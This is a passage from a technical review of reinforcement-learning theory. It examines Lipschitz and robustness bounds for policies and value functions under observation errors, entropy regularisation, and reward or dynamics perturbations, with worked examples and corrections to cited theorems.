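Acting on one perturbed state reduces value by at most $2L_Q\varepsilon$, and by the performance difference lemma, perturbations at every step reduce it by at most $2L_Q\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, even though the policy is discontinuous. This argument fails for a policy that is greedy with respect to an inaccurate critic. If $\Delta$ and $L_Q$ are those of the critic, the action still stays the same within the radius, but beyond it the critic may assign nearly equal values to two actions when one of them is disastrous.

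### Bounds too large to be informative

With rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, no two returns can differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The corrected SA-MDP bound equals this range multiplied by $\mathrm{TV}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest total variation distance. The bound is therefore informative only if $\mathrm{TV}$ is below $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. If a policy adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a mean action, and a false observation shifts that mean by a small distance $d$, the total variation distance is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is then informative only if every permitted observation error shifts the mean action by less than about $0.025\sigma$.

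For a deterministic policy, the total variation distance is 1 as soon as the action changes at all, so the bound always exceeds the range. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, therefore measure the distance between the actions themselves and obtain the factor

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(L_r+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}L_P\Big)$$

for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The bracket is an upper estimate of $L_{Q,a}$, but its $L_P$ measures transitions by total variation, which makes it infinite in most deterministic simulators. The Wasserstein form avoids this problem.

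The two kinds of bound can differ greatly for the same policy. In a version of the running example, walls at $-1$ and 1 keep the rewards bounded, and the policy adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ to the action $-0.7s$. For observation errors of 0.01, the Wasserstein argument still gives a largest loss of 0.115. The total variation distance is about 0.028, which gives an SA-MDP bound of 5.6, almost 50 times as large. With $\sigma=0.01$, the Wasserstein bound stays the same, but the SA-MDP bound rises to 55, although the largest possible difference in return is 10.

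A bound can stay tight when the discount factor is near 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ the process bound for the original running example rises from 0.164 to 1.96, and the actual worst-case loss rises to exactly the same value, because an error that recurs for longer does more damage. The constants are more often the problem. To compute $L_Q$ from the separate constants of the policy and the environment, Rachelson and Lagoudakis need $\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)<1$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, any policy that reacts to the state can meet this condition only if $L_P$ is below 1. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* calls that assumption "very unrealistic", because all states would then move closer together whenever the agent took the same actions from them. The action-gap radius also tends to shrink as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The estimate of $L_Q$ in its denominator grows,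 while the gap often stays about the same because a single wrong action may do little more than delay the agent by a step.

Global constants cause a separate problem because they also count states the agent rarely visits. Andam and colleagues replace the maximum over states in the SA-MDP bound with an average over the states the unperturbed policy visits, weighted by discounted time. Suppose false observations can change the action completely in states that account for 0.1 per cent of this time, and nowhere else. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the bound with the maximum is 20,000, far above the value function's possible range of 200, while the bound with the average is 20. The averaged bound remains valid even if an adversary steers the agent into states it would not normally visit, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ already allows for the worst outcome after the first wrong action.

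For a neural network, even the policy's Lipschitz constant is usually an estimate. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the norms of the weight matrices to obtain an upper bound on this constant, then inserts it into the SA-MDP bound. Setting individual weights to zero cannot increase these norms, so pruning never increases the bound on the loss, but it can increase the actual loss. For example, if a network computes $10s$ in two hidden units and subtracts one from the other, its output is always zero and sensor errors have no effect. Deleting one of the two output weights lowers the product of norms from 20 to about 14 but raises the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to 10 for positive $s$. The paper's title therefore overstates its theorem, which applies only to the bound.

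Wu and colleagues point out that a policy with a large global Lipschitz constant is not necessarily fragile. The constant gives only an upper bound on the performance loss, so the actual loss can be well below a large bound, or even zero.

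## What entropy regularisation does to value and policy smoothness

An entropy bonus makes the best policy change gradually as the action values change, but it does not make the action values change gradually as the state changes. It therefore improves the smoothness guarantee for the policy but not for the value function, and it reduces task reward.

### The soft Bellman backup

With an entropy bonus, the agent no longer takes the single action with the highest value. It chooses a probability distribution $p$ over the actions and weighs average value against randomness. Geist and colleagues obtain the new backup by solving this trade-off separately in each state. If the actions have values $q(a)$, the agent maximises

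$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(p).$$

Let $Z=\sum_a \exp(q(a)/\alpha)$ and $\pi(a)=\exp(q(a)/\alpha)/Z$, which is the softmax distribution. Then $q(a)=\alpha\ln\pi(a)+\alpha\ln Z$, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\alpha\ln Z-\alpha\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)} .$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $\pi$, which is zero when $p=\pi$ and positive otherwise. The softmax distribution is therefore the unique best choice, and the maximum is $\alpha\ln Z$, the log-sum-exp of the action values. The soft Bellman equation puts it where the ordinary one has a maximum:

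$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\alpha\ln\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

Log-sum-exp is never below the largest action value and exceeds it by at most $\alpha\ln|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. For two actions with values 1 and 0, it is 1.31 at $\alpha=1$ and barely above 1 at $\alpha=0.1$.

### The same bound at every temperature

If no action value changes by more than $\delta$, log-sum-exp changes by at most $\delta$, just like the maximum in the proof for $V^*$. This follows from two properties: log-sum-exp never falls when an action value rises, and adding a constant to every action value adds the same constant to the result. The new action values are at most the old ones plus $\delta$, so the new log-sum-exp is at most the old one plus $\delta$. Swapping old and new gives the other direction. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov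 decision processes and games* (2026) uses the gradient instead. Its entries are the softmax probabilities, which are non-negative and sum to 1, so the same bound follows.

The recursion for the Lipschitz constant is therefore the old one, $L_{n+1}=L_r+\gamma L_PL_n$, with $L_r$ and $L_P$ measuring changes in the state for a fixed action. If $\gamma L_P<1$, the soft-optimal value function satisfies

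$$L_V\le\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P}.$$

Asadi and colleagues prove this bound for a family of backups, including the maximum, the plain average and a log-sum-exp that averages over the actions instead of summing. The bound does not depend on the temperature $\alpha$, so with $L_r=1$, $L_P=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, it is 10 whether $\alpha$ is 0.001 or 1,000.

The true steepness of the value function can still rise or fall with the temperature, because the slope of log-sum-exp is the average of the action values' slopes, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For example, if an agent chooses once between two actions worth $10s$ and $-10s$, with $s$ between $-1$ and 1, the ordinary optimal value is $10|s|$, with slope 10. At $\alpha=100$ the agent chooses almost at random, so the two slopes nearly cancel and the soft value has a slope of at most 1. If the agent instead chooses between stopping, worth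 0, and driving on, worth $-10|s|$, the ordinary optimal value is flat because the agent can always stop. The soft value has a slope of 5 next to $s=0$ at every positive temperature, because the agent drives on half the time there.

Some algorithms penalise departures from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) shows that the temperature then enters the bound. If the log-probabilities of the reference policy have Lipschitz constant $L_\kappa$ in the state, each backup can add $\alpha L_\kappa$ to the constant of the soft value. Solving the recursion with this extra term gives

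$$L_V\le\frac{L_r+\alpha L_\kappa}{1-\gamma L_P}.$$

A higher temperature ties the agent more closely to the reference policy, so abrupt changes in that policy have a larger effect. The true effect levels off once the agent copies the reference. If the reference policy is uniform, $L_\kappa=0$ and the bound no longer depends on temperature.

### Why no temperature can guarantee a Lipschitz value function

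The bound still requires $\gamma L_P<1$. In a simple case that violates this condition, no temperature is high enough to compensate.

Suppose the actions affect neither the reward nor the next state. All actions in a state then have the same value, the softmax policy is uniform, and log-sum-exp equals that common value plus $\alpha\ln|\mathcal A|$. The agent collects this bonus at every step, so

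$$V_\alpha(s)=V_0(s)+\frac{\alpha\ln|\mathcal A|}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V_0$ is the value without entropy. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation confirms it. The extra term is the same in every state, so $V_\alpha$ has exactly the slope of $V_0$, and if $V_0$ is not Lipschitz, neither is $V_\alpha$.

In the system with walls, a displacement of 0.0001 from the balance point lowers the value by 63.4 at $\gamma=0.99$. If the agent is given two buttons that do nothing, the entropy bonus adds the same amount in every state, so the difference stays at 63.4. With $\alpha=1$, the soft value is 69.3 at the balance point and 5.9 next to it. With $\alpha=1000$, both values are above 69,000 and the difference is unchanged. In the logistic-map example of Harder and Peitz, the soft value likewise stays nowhere differentiable at any temperature once $\gamma\ge1/2$. An energy penalty that depends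 only on the action does not smooth the value either, because it also adds the same amount in every state.

Any theorem that derives smoothness from entropy must therefore also assume something about the dynamics. In *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) study very large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of everyone's states. They prove that this distribution has a unique equilibrium if the temperature exceeds a threshold. However high the temperature, their theorem also requires the Lipschitz constant of the transitions to be smaller than the share of next-state probability that is the same for every state and action.

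### How fast a softmax policy changes with the state

The policy does benefit from entropy. Suppose there are finitely many actions and each soft action value has Lipschitz constant $L_Q$ in the state. Misreading the state by $\varepsilon$ then changes each action value by at most $\delta=L_Q\varepsilon$. Take any group of actions, such as all those that steer left. The log-odds that the policy picks from this group are

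$$\ln\sum_{a\in\text{group}}e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}-\ln\sum_{a\notin\text{group}}e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Each term changes by at most $\delta/\alpha$, because log-sum-exp does not amplify differences, so the log-odds change by at most $2\delta/\alpha$. A probability changes at most a quarter as fast as its log-odds. The total variation distance is the largest change in probability over all such groups, and so

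$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\le\frac{L_Q\,\varepsilon}{2\alpha}.$$

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves the closely related result that the softmax function has Lipschitz constant $1/(2\alpha)$ when the same $\ell_p$ norm measures its inputs and outputs, and that no smaller constant works. Many earlier proofs used a constant twice as large. Nair's theorem, applied to the largest change in any action value, bounds the change in each action's probability by $L_Q\varepsilon/(2\alpha)$, and the log-odds argument extends this bound to groups of actions. This also removes the factor $|\mathcal A|$ from the smooth-policy theorem of Bukharin and colleagues. In the two-action example of the previous section, the policy's $L_1$ Lipschitz constant falls from 139 to 69. With 18 actions, it would fall by a factor of 18.

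As with the action-gap radius, only changes in the differences between action values matter. If the difference between any two action values has Lipschitz constant $L_\Delta$, the bound becomes $L_\Delta\varepsilon/(4\alpha)$. This is never worse than the first bound because $L_\Delta\le2L_Q$.

The smoothness costs task reward. Geist and colleagues prove that the soft-optimal policy can earn up to $\alpha\ln|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$ less than the ordinary optimal policy. The following figures are for $L_Q=10$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, two actions and $\gamma=0.99$:

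| Temperature | Bound on total variation | Exact worst case | Largest loss of task return due to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.9999 | 0.69 |

At $\alpha=0.01$ the bound gives no information, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. No proof could make the bound much smaller, because the policy itself can change almost completely. If one action is ahead by 0.1 at the true state and behind by 0.1 at the observed state, its probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005. At $\alpha=1$ the error barely changes the policy, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, entropy regularisation may reduce its return by 69 units out of a possible 100.

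Which row applies depends on the reward scale and on tuning. In *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, tuning on three small control tasks gave temperatures of about 53 for CartPole, 0.22 for Acrobot and 0.19 for MountainCar. At a temperature of 0.2, the bound stays below 0.05 only if the misreading changes no action value by more than 0.02.

The same softmax step appears in proofs about other kinds of error. Akbaş and colleagues again find that the Lipschitz constant of the soft action value does not involve the temperature $\alpha$, while that of the policy is proportional to $1/\alpha$, this time for changes in the population's distribution. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how the policies of large language models depend on their rewards, uses the step to show that the soft-optimal policy varies continuously with the reward function. If every reward changes by at most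 $\rho$, the soft action values change by at most $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ and the policy by at most $\rho/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$ in total variation. This argument compares two rewards in the same state, so it does not bound the effect of a faulty sensor.

### From the policy to the return

Inserting the softmax bound into the corrected SA-MDP bound gives a largest loss of

$$\frac{R_{\max}L_Q\,\varepsilon}{\alpha(1-\gamma)^2}$$

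for a softmax policy that misreads every state by up to $\varepsilon$. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\alpha=1$ and the figures above, this is 1,000, five times the largest possible difference in return. The performance difference lemma gives a more useful result when a single action matters little. If the task values of the actions in one state never differ by more than $G$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{G\,L_Q\,\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)},$$

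which is 5 for $G=1$.

The loss of soft return, which counts the entropy bonuses as earnings, is smaller still. The derivation of the soft backup showed that using a distribution $p$ in place of the soft-optimal $\pi$ costs $\alpha$ times the divergence of $p$ from $\pi$. When $p$ is the softmax for a misread state, this is at most $L_Q^2\varepsilon^2/(2\alpha)$ per step, so the total loss of soft return is at most

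$$\frac{L_Q^2\,\varepsilon^2}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)},$$

or 0.5 at $\alpha=1$. Halving the sensor error divides this bound by four. The task return may fall by more, because a misreading can raise the entropy while it lowers the reward.

All three guarantees fail if the policy becomes greedy at deployment, as is common. Where the soft values of two actions cross, the greedy policy switches completely from one action to the other, however high the temperature was during training. The action-gap radius is the only guarantee that remains, and it does not depend on how the agent explored.

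In the running example, $s'=1.2s+a$ with reward $-|s|$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the action $a$ can be any real number, so an integral replaces the sum in log-sum-exp. The integral is the same in every state because the agent can shift its action to offset $1.2s$ exactly. The soft-optimal value is therefore $-|s|$ plus a constant, with Lipschitz constant 1 at every temperature $\alpha$. The soft-optimal policy is $a=-1.2s$ plus a random error with a double-exponential distribution and an average size of $\alpha/\gamma$.

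At $\alpha=0.09$ the average error is 0.1. A sensor that always reads 0.01 too low then reduces discounted task return by only 0.006, compared with 0.108 for the same policy without the noise. However, the random errors reduce return by 0.9 even when the sensor is perfect. Removing the noise at deployment recovers this 0.9 but raises the loss from the sensor's error back to 0.108. The average action has a slope of $-1.2$ at every temperature, so training with more entropy would not have made the deployed controller less sensitive.

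### The soft value is not the task return

The bound that does not depend on temperature applies to the soft value, but an operator usually cares about the same policy's task return. This return averages the action values using softmax weights, which can change with the state at a rate proportional to $1/\alpha$.

Asadi and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of this weighted average by $\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}+V_{\max}|\mathcal A|/\alpha$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The constant for log-sum-exp is 1. The growth with $1/\alpha$ is an artefact of the bound when the same values are both averaged and used to set the weights. In that case, dividing the temperature and all the values by ten also divides the average by ten, so the average's steepest slope over all possible values does not depend on the temperature. This slope is at most $1+2\ln|\mathcal A|$.

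The slope of the policy's expected return can grow as $\alpha$ shrinks when the action weights come from an inaccurate critic. Suppose an agent makes one decision in state $s$ between action A, which always earns 1, and action B, which always earns 0, but the critic estimates the difference between them as $10s$. The softmax policy picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-10s/\alpha})$, which is also its expected return. The slope at $s=0$ is $2.5/\alpha$, which is 2.5 at $\alpha=1$ and 250 at $\alpha=0.01$. The optimal return is 1 in every state, so its slope is zero.

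A policy that is exactly soft-optimal avoids this when $\gamma L_P<1$. Where it switches quickly between two actions, their soft values differ by only a few multiples of $\alpha$. Their task values can differ by more, but only by the entropy bonuses, which also shrink in proportion to $\alpha$. The fast switch therefore has little effect on the return. Because the soft value exceeds the task return by between 0 and $\alpha\ln|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, a single push of size $\varepsilon$ costs such a policy at most

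$$\frac{L_r\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma L_P}+\frac{\alpha\ln|\mathcal A|}{1-\gamma}$$

in task return. Trained networks are not exactly soft-optimal, so for them the example with the inaccurate critic is the more realistic warning.

### A condition for Gaussian policies

With continuous actions, algorithms such as SAC usually draw the action from a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ come from the actor network. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, give a Lipschitz theorem for this case. They use any available estimate of a value function to bound the unknown optimal one from above and below, and they need a Lipschitz constant to extend the bounds from sampled states to a continuous space. Their theorem covers every Gaussian policy whose standard deviation is at least $\sigma_{\min}$.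 If

$$\gamma L_P(1+L_{\mathcal N})<1,\qquad L_{\mathcal N}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}^{2}\sqrt{2\pi e}},$$

they conclude that the policy's soft action value has the Lipschitz constant

$$L_Q=\frac{L_r+\gamma L_P\,\alpha/\sigma_{\min}}{1-\gamma L_P(1+L_{\mathcal N})}.$$

The condition is severe for narrow policies. It requires $\gamma L_P < 0.81$ at $\sigma_{\min}=1$ and $\gamma L_P < 0.04$ at $\sigma_{\min}=0.1$. At $\sigma_{\min}=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the transitions would have to bring any two states at least 24 times closer together in a single step. Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be hard to satisfy in practice.

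The proof of the condition replaces $L_\pi$ with $L_{\mathcal N}$ in Rachelson and Lagoudakis's theorem, which requires $\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)<1$, but the two constants measure different things. $L_\pi$ measures how far the action distribution moves when the state changes, whereas $L_{\mathcal N}$ is the steepest slope of the Gaussian density as the action changes. A very narrow Gaussian has a steep density even if it is the same in every state, in which case $L_\pi=0$. Because of this substitution, the condition, taken at face value, suggests that a nearly deterministic policy almost always endangers the smoothness of the value function. The units do not match either, since $L_{\mathcal N}$ changes with the inverse square of the action's units.

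The substitution can also make the condition too weak, because it does not limit the slope of the mean. Let the next state be $0.5a$ and the reward $s$, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, and let the mean action be $-1$ for negative states and $+1$ for all others. Then $\gamma L_P(1+L_{\mathcal N})\approx0.56$, so the condition holds. But the value function jumps by about 2.3 at $s=0$, because the policy sends the agent to different places on either side of that point. The theorem is therefore false without a further assumption on $\mu(s)$.

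The Wasserstein distance supplies that assumption. Two Gaussians are at most $|\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)|+0.8\,|\sigma(s)-\sigma(\hat s)|$ apart, so $L_\pi\le L_\mu+0.8L_\sigma$, where $L_\mu$ and $L_\sigma$ are the Lipschitz constants of the mean and the standard deviation. With this value, the condition of Dann and colleagues becomes

$$\gamma\big(L_P^s+L_P^a(L_\mu+0.8L_\sigma)\big)<1 .$$

The width of the distribution no longer appears, and only the rate at which it changes matters. The width still affects the entropy bonus, whose slope is at most $\alpha L_\sigma/\sigma_{\min}$. If the policy has a fixed width, the bonus is the same in every state and does not add to the steepness.

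*Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* develops the same two-sided bounds further, working with log-sum-exp, and needs no condition on $\sigma$. The restriction to wide Gaussians therefore comes from the 2023 proof, not from the problem itself.

### Action noise smooths only what actions can reach

Random actions can still smooth a value function, as Wang and colleagues showed with a heat-equation analysis. Rudd-Jones and colleagues compare a stochastic policy to a low-pass filter. The filter acts on the action, so its effect on the state depends on which parts of the state the action can change.

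Suppose the next state is $g(s)+b\,a$, for a number $b$ that measures the strength of the actuator, and the policy draws $a$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The next state is then $g(s)+b\mu(s)$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma|b|$. In one dimension, the argument for state noise carries over. If rewards span a range $R$,

$$L_V\le L_r+\frac{0.4\,\gamma R\,L_P^\pi}{(1-\gamma)\,\sigma|b|},$$

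where $L_P^\pi$ is the constant of the closed-loop dynamics without noise. For $L_r=R=1$, $L_P^\pi=1.2$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the bound is 476 with $b=1$ and about 47,500 with $b=0.01$. As $b$ shrinks to zero it grows without limit, which is the case of actions that do nothing.

When the state has several dimensions, an action may affect only some of them. For example, a drone's reward might be the sum of a term that depends on its position and a term that depends on the wind. The propellers move the drone but do not affect the wind, so the value function is also the sum of a position term and a wind term. Noise in the propeller commands smooths the position term, but if the wind follows the logistic map, the wind term remains nowhere differentiable for $\gamma\ge1/2$, however random the commands are.

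Noise can also reach a coordinate indirectly. A motor changes a robot's velocity immediately and its position one step later, so random motor commands blur the velocity after one step and the position after two. With linear dynamics and a linear policy, this delay is harmless because only a few rewards arrive before the noise has spread. Those rewards keep their original slopes, but the noise smooths the value of all later rewards.

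The amount of noise in the policy depends on both the temperature $\alpha$ and the curvature of the soft action value. If the soft action value falls off around the best action as $-k(a-a^*)^2/2$, the soft-optimal policy is a Gaussian with variance $\alpha/k$. At $\alpha=0.1$, its standard deviation is 0.32 for $k=1$ and 0.03 for $k=100$. The agent therefore acts less randomly where precise actions matter more, and entropy regularisation smooths the value function less there.

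## What the robustness theorems for maximum-entropy methods cover

Entropy-regularised methods, also called maximum-entropy methods, have a reputation for robustness, which several papers support with theorems. Most of these theorems cover changes in the reward. Some cover changes in the dynamics, but under conditions that exclude even a tiny push in a deterministic simulator.

### Entropy as protection against changed rewards

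Maximising reward plus an entropy bonus amounts to preparing for an imaginary adversary who changes the rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein et al., 2022) gives the argument in a general form. For a single state with $|\mathcal A|$ actions, we can subtract the penalty $\alpha(\ln|\mathcal A|-\mathcal H(\pi))$ instead of adding the bonus $\alpha\mathcal H(\pi)$. The penalty is zero for a uniformly random policy and $\alpha\ln|\mathcal A|$ for a deterministic one. The two objectives differ by a constant, so they have the same best policy.

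Now let an adversary subtract an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward of each action, where a negative $\Delta(a)$ is an increase. The adversary must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\le1 .$$

This constraint caps the reduction for any single action at $\alpha\ln|\mathcal A|$, and it forces the adversary to balance reductions for some actions with increases for others. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

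$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[\frac{\Delta(a)}{\alpha}-\ln\big(|\mathcal A|\,\pi(a)\big)\Big]\le\ln\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\Big)\le0 .$$

The adversary can therefore lower the expected reward by at most $\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\ln(|\mathcal A|\pi(a))$, which is exactly the penalty. Choosing $\Delta(a)=\alpha\ln(|\mathcal A|\pi(a))$ achieves this maximum, so the worst-case reward is

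$$r'(a)=r(a)-\alpha\ln\pi(a)-\alpha\ln|\mathcal A| .$$

The adversary takes reward away from the actions that the policy favours and adds it to the others. With rewards of 2 and 1 and $\alpha=1$, the results are:

| Policy | Expected reward | Penalty | Lowest reward the adversary can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 2 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Softmax (73 and 27 per cent) | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
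| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Against the softmax policy, the adversary lowers the reward of 2 by 0.38 and raises the reward of 1 by 0.62. Both actions then earn 1.62, so the agent cannot gain by changing its probabilities. The same argument applies in every state of a task with many steps, with soft action values in place of immediate rewards.

The protection covers only changes that favour some actions over others in the same state. If the reward in part of the loading dock falls for every action the robot can take there, every $\Delta(a)$ in those states is positive, and the change is outside the set, however small. The temperature also limits the protection. With two actions and $\alpha=0.1$, the set excludes any change that lowers a reward by more than 0.07.

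Eysenbach and Levine had already proved a similar equivalence, but without the constant $\alpha\ln|\mathcal A|$, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021 preprint, ICLR 2022). In the example, their worst-case reward is 2.31 for both actions, more than either action originally earned. Their adversary seems able only to raise rewards, and a higher temperature seems to shrink the set of changes the policy can withstand. Brekelmans and colleagues trace both oddities to the missing constant. Once it is included, the set grows with the temperature.

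Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness by running SAC on four simulated control tasks and scoring it on the reward $r-\ln\pi$. SAC did well, while a method without entropy did not. But the average of this reward is the maximum-entropy objective at temperature 1, so the test mostly confirms that SAC optimises what it was designed to optimise. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) reports a more independent test, in which SAC was trained on an altered reward and scored on the true one. In a pendulum task and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, some entropy gave better results than none, but performance declined at the highest entropy settings.

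### A lower bound for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem concerns an adversary who replaces the transition probabilities $p$ with others, $\tilde p$. It covers tasks of $T$ steps without discounting, requires every reward to be positive and fixes the temperature at 1. The agent must train on a different, pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\ln r(s,a)+\mathcal H\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

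whose second term favours states with random transitions. For discrete states and actions, the adversary may choose any dynamics that satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\ln\sum_{a',s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The proof turns changed dynamics into changed rewards. It writes the return under $\tilde p$ as an average over trajectories from $p$, with each trajectory weighted by the ratio of its two probabilities. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality turns these weights into a sum of terms $\ln(p/\tilde p)$, subtracted from the average log reward. Each term acts like a reward reduction $\Delta$, so the earlier duality applies, now to the action and the next state together. If $\bar J(\pi)$ is the maximum-entropy objective for the reward $\bar r$ under the training dynamics, the expected return under every permitted $\tilde p$ is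 at least

$$T\,e^{\bar J(\pi)-\varepsilon}.$$

The printed theorem omits $\varepsilon$ from this formula, and without it the bound is false. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss at each of two steps, transitions are deterministic and every reward is 1. The return is 2 whatever the dynamics, but the printed lower bound is 8. Even the unchanged dynamics need a budget of $\varepsilon=2\ln2$, and with that value the corrected bound is exactly 2. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) includes the budget in its versions of both the reward and dynamics theorems. The correction leaves Eysenbach and Levine's central claim intact, because for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the policy that maximises $\bar J$ still maximises the lower bound.

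The pessimistic reward is a greater obstacle in practice. Its factor $1/T$ makes reward weak relative to entropy. With $T=100$, an agent choosing between rewards of 10 and 1, with no later consequences, picks the 10 only 50.6 per cent of the time. On Eysenbach and Levine's second reading, training with an ordinary reward $r$ implicitly solves a robust problem for another reward. When every transition is equally random, that other reward is proportional to $e^{Tr}$. At $T=100$, a difference of 0.1 in $r$ becomes a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee may concern an objective very different from the user's.

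### How entropy affects the size of the set

For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine also prove a lemma that the budget $\varepsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy. They conclude that a larger entropy coefficient, their name for the temperature, makes the policy robust to a larger set of dynamics. Many versions of SAC adjust the temperature to keep entropy above a chosen minimum, which on this reading also guarantees a minimum budget.

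However, a more random policy also uses up more of the budget before the adversary changes anything. The inequality behind the theorem shows that the left side of the constraint is at least the total entropy of the actions and next states plus the total Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $\tilde p$. The adversary can therefore use only the budget beyond that entropy to make changes. With discrete states, a budget equal to the policy's entropy, which is all the lemma guarantees, allows no change. The lemma therefore does not prove that more entropy protects against larger disturbances, and the evidence for that claim is experimental.

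In the experiments, a simulated arm pushed a puck to a goal. When Eysenbach and Levine placed an obstacle on the usual route, SAC with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 often got around it, because its random actions took the puck along many routes. With a coefficient of 0.00001, the puck almost always hit the obstacle. In another test, they moved the puck in a random direction after the arm had pushed for 20 steps. Every policy did well without the displacement, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with larger displacements.

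Eysenbach and Levine searched for the worst position of the hole in a task where a robot inserts a peg. Policies trained with and without entropy both succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and at larger distances neither did. When the robots' masses differed from those in training, SAC with a large entropy coefficient was at least competitive with two methods that train against an adversary. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appears only at relatively large coefficients.

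High temperatures can also lead to worse policies. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that maximising entropy can make training converge to suboptimal policies in complex control problems. It also cites robotics studies in which SAC found worse solutions than PPO, another widely used training algorithm.

### Entropy over states instead of actions

An agent can take very random actions and still follow roughly the same route every time. Ashlag and colleagues therefore study a bonus for state entropy, the entropy of the distribution $d(s)$ that gives the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state. The same duality applies, but the adversary now trades reductions between states instead of between actions. If there are $S$ states and the adversary lowers the policy's average reward in state $s$ by $\Delta(s)$, the constraint is

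$$\alpha\ln\Big(\frac1S\sum_s e^{\Delta(s)/\alpha}\Big)\le\varepsilon .$$

The policy's average reward falls by at most $\alpha(\ln S-\mathcal H(d))+\varepsilon$. As the temperature approaches zero, the set allows reward reductions of up to $\varepsilon$ in every state. As the temperature grows, the set expands until only the average reduction over all states has to be at most $\varepsilon$. With two states and $\varepsilon=0.5$, one state can then lose 1 if the other loses nothing. State entropy therefore protects against a large loss in one place, such as a part of the loading dock where every action starts to earn less reward.

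For positive rewards, Ashlag and colleagues also prove a lower bound under changed dynamics. It covers any change for which

$$\alpha\ln\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\Big(\frac{d(s)}{\tilde d(s)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big)\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\tilde d$ is the state distribution under the new dynamics. The condition concerns where the agent ends up, so it is easier to interpret than one on transition probabilities. Adding a policy-entropy bonus at the same temperature leaves this set unchanged but weakens the bound. The authors do not claim that the bound is tight, and in their experiments policy entropy often helped.

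Agents learned to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid and were then tested on changed versions of it, with 25 training runs per method and 200 test episodes per policy. For a fair comparison, each method used the largest coefficient that reduced performance on the original grid by less than 5 per cent. State entropy was clearly best when a long wall blocked part of the grid, and it also helped most when the goal moved. With seven scattered obstacles, both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more. State entropy also did better when a wall blocked the usual path in a puck-pushing task.

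The lower bound does not explain these results. If a wall occupies a cell that the agent sometimes visited in training, $\tilde d(s)=0$ there while $d(s)$ is positive, so the ratio is infinite and the change lies outside the set. The gains also depend on how training estimates state entropy. With only four episodes per estimate, the advantage over policy entropy was no longer clear, but performance in the original task hardly changed, so a developer who tests only in the original environment would miss the loss.

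### What an entropy bonus cannot reproduce

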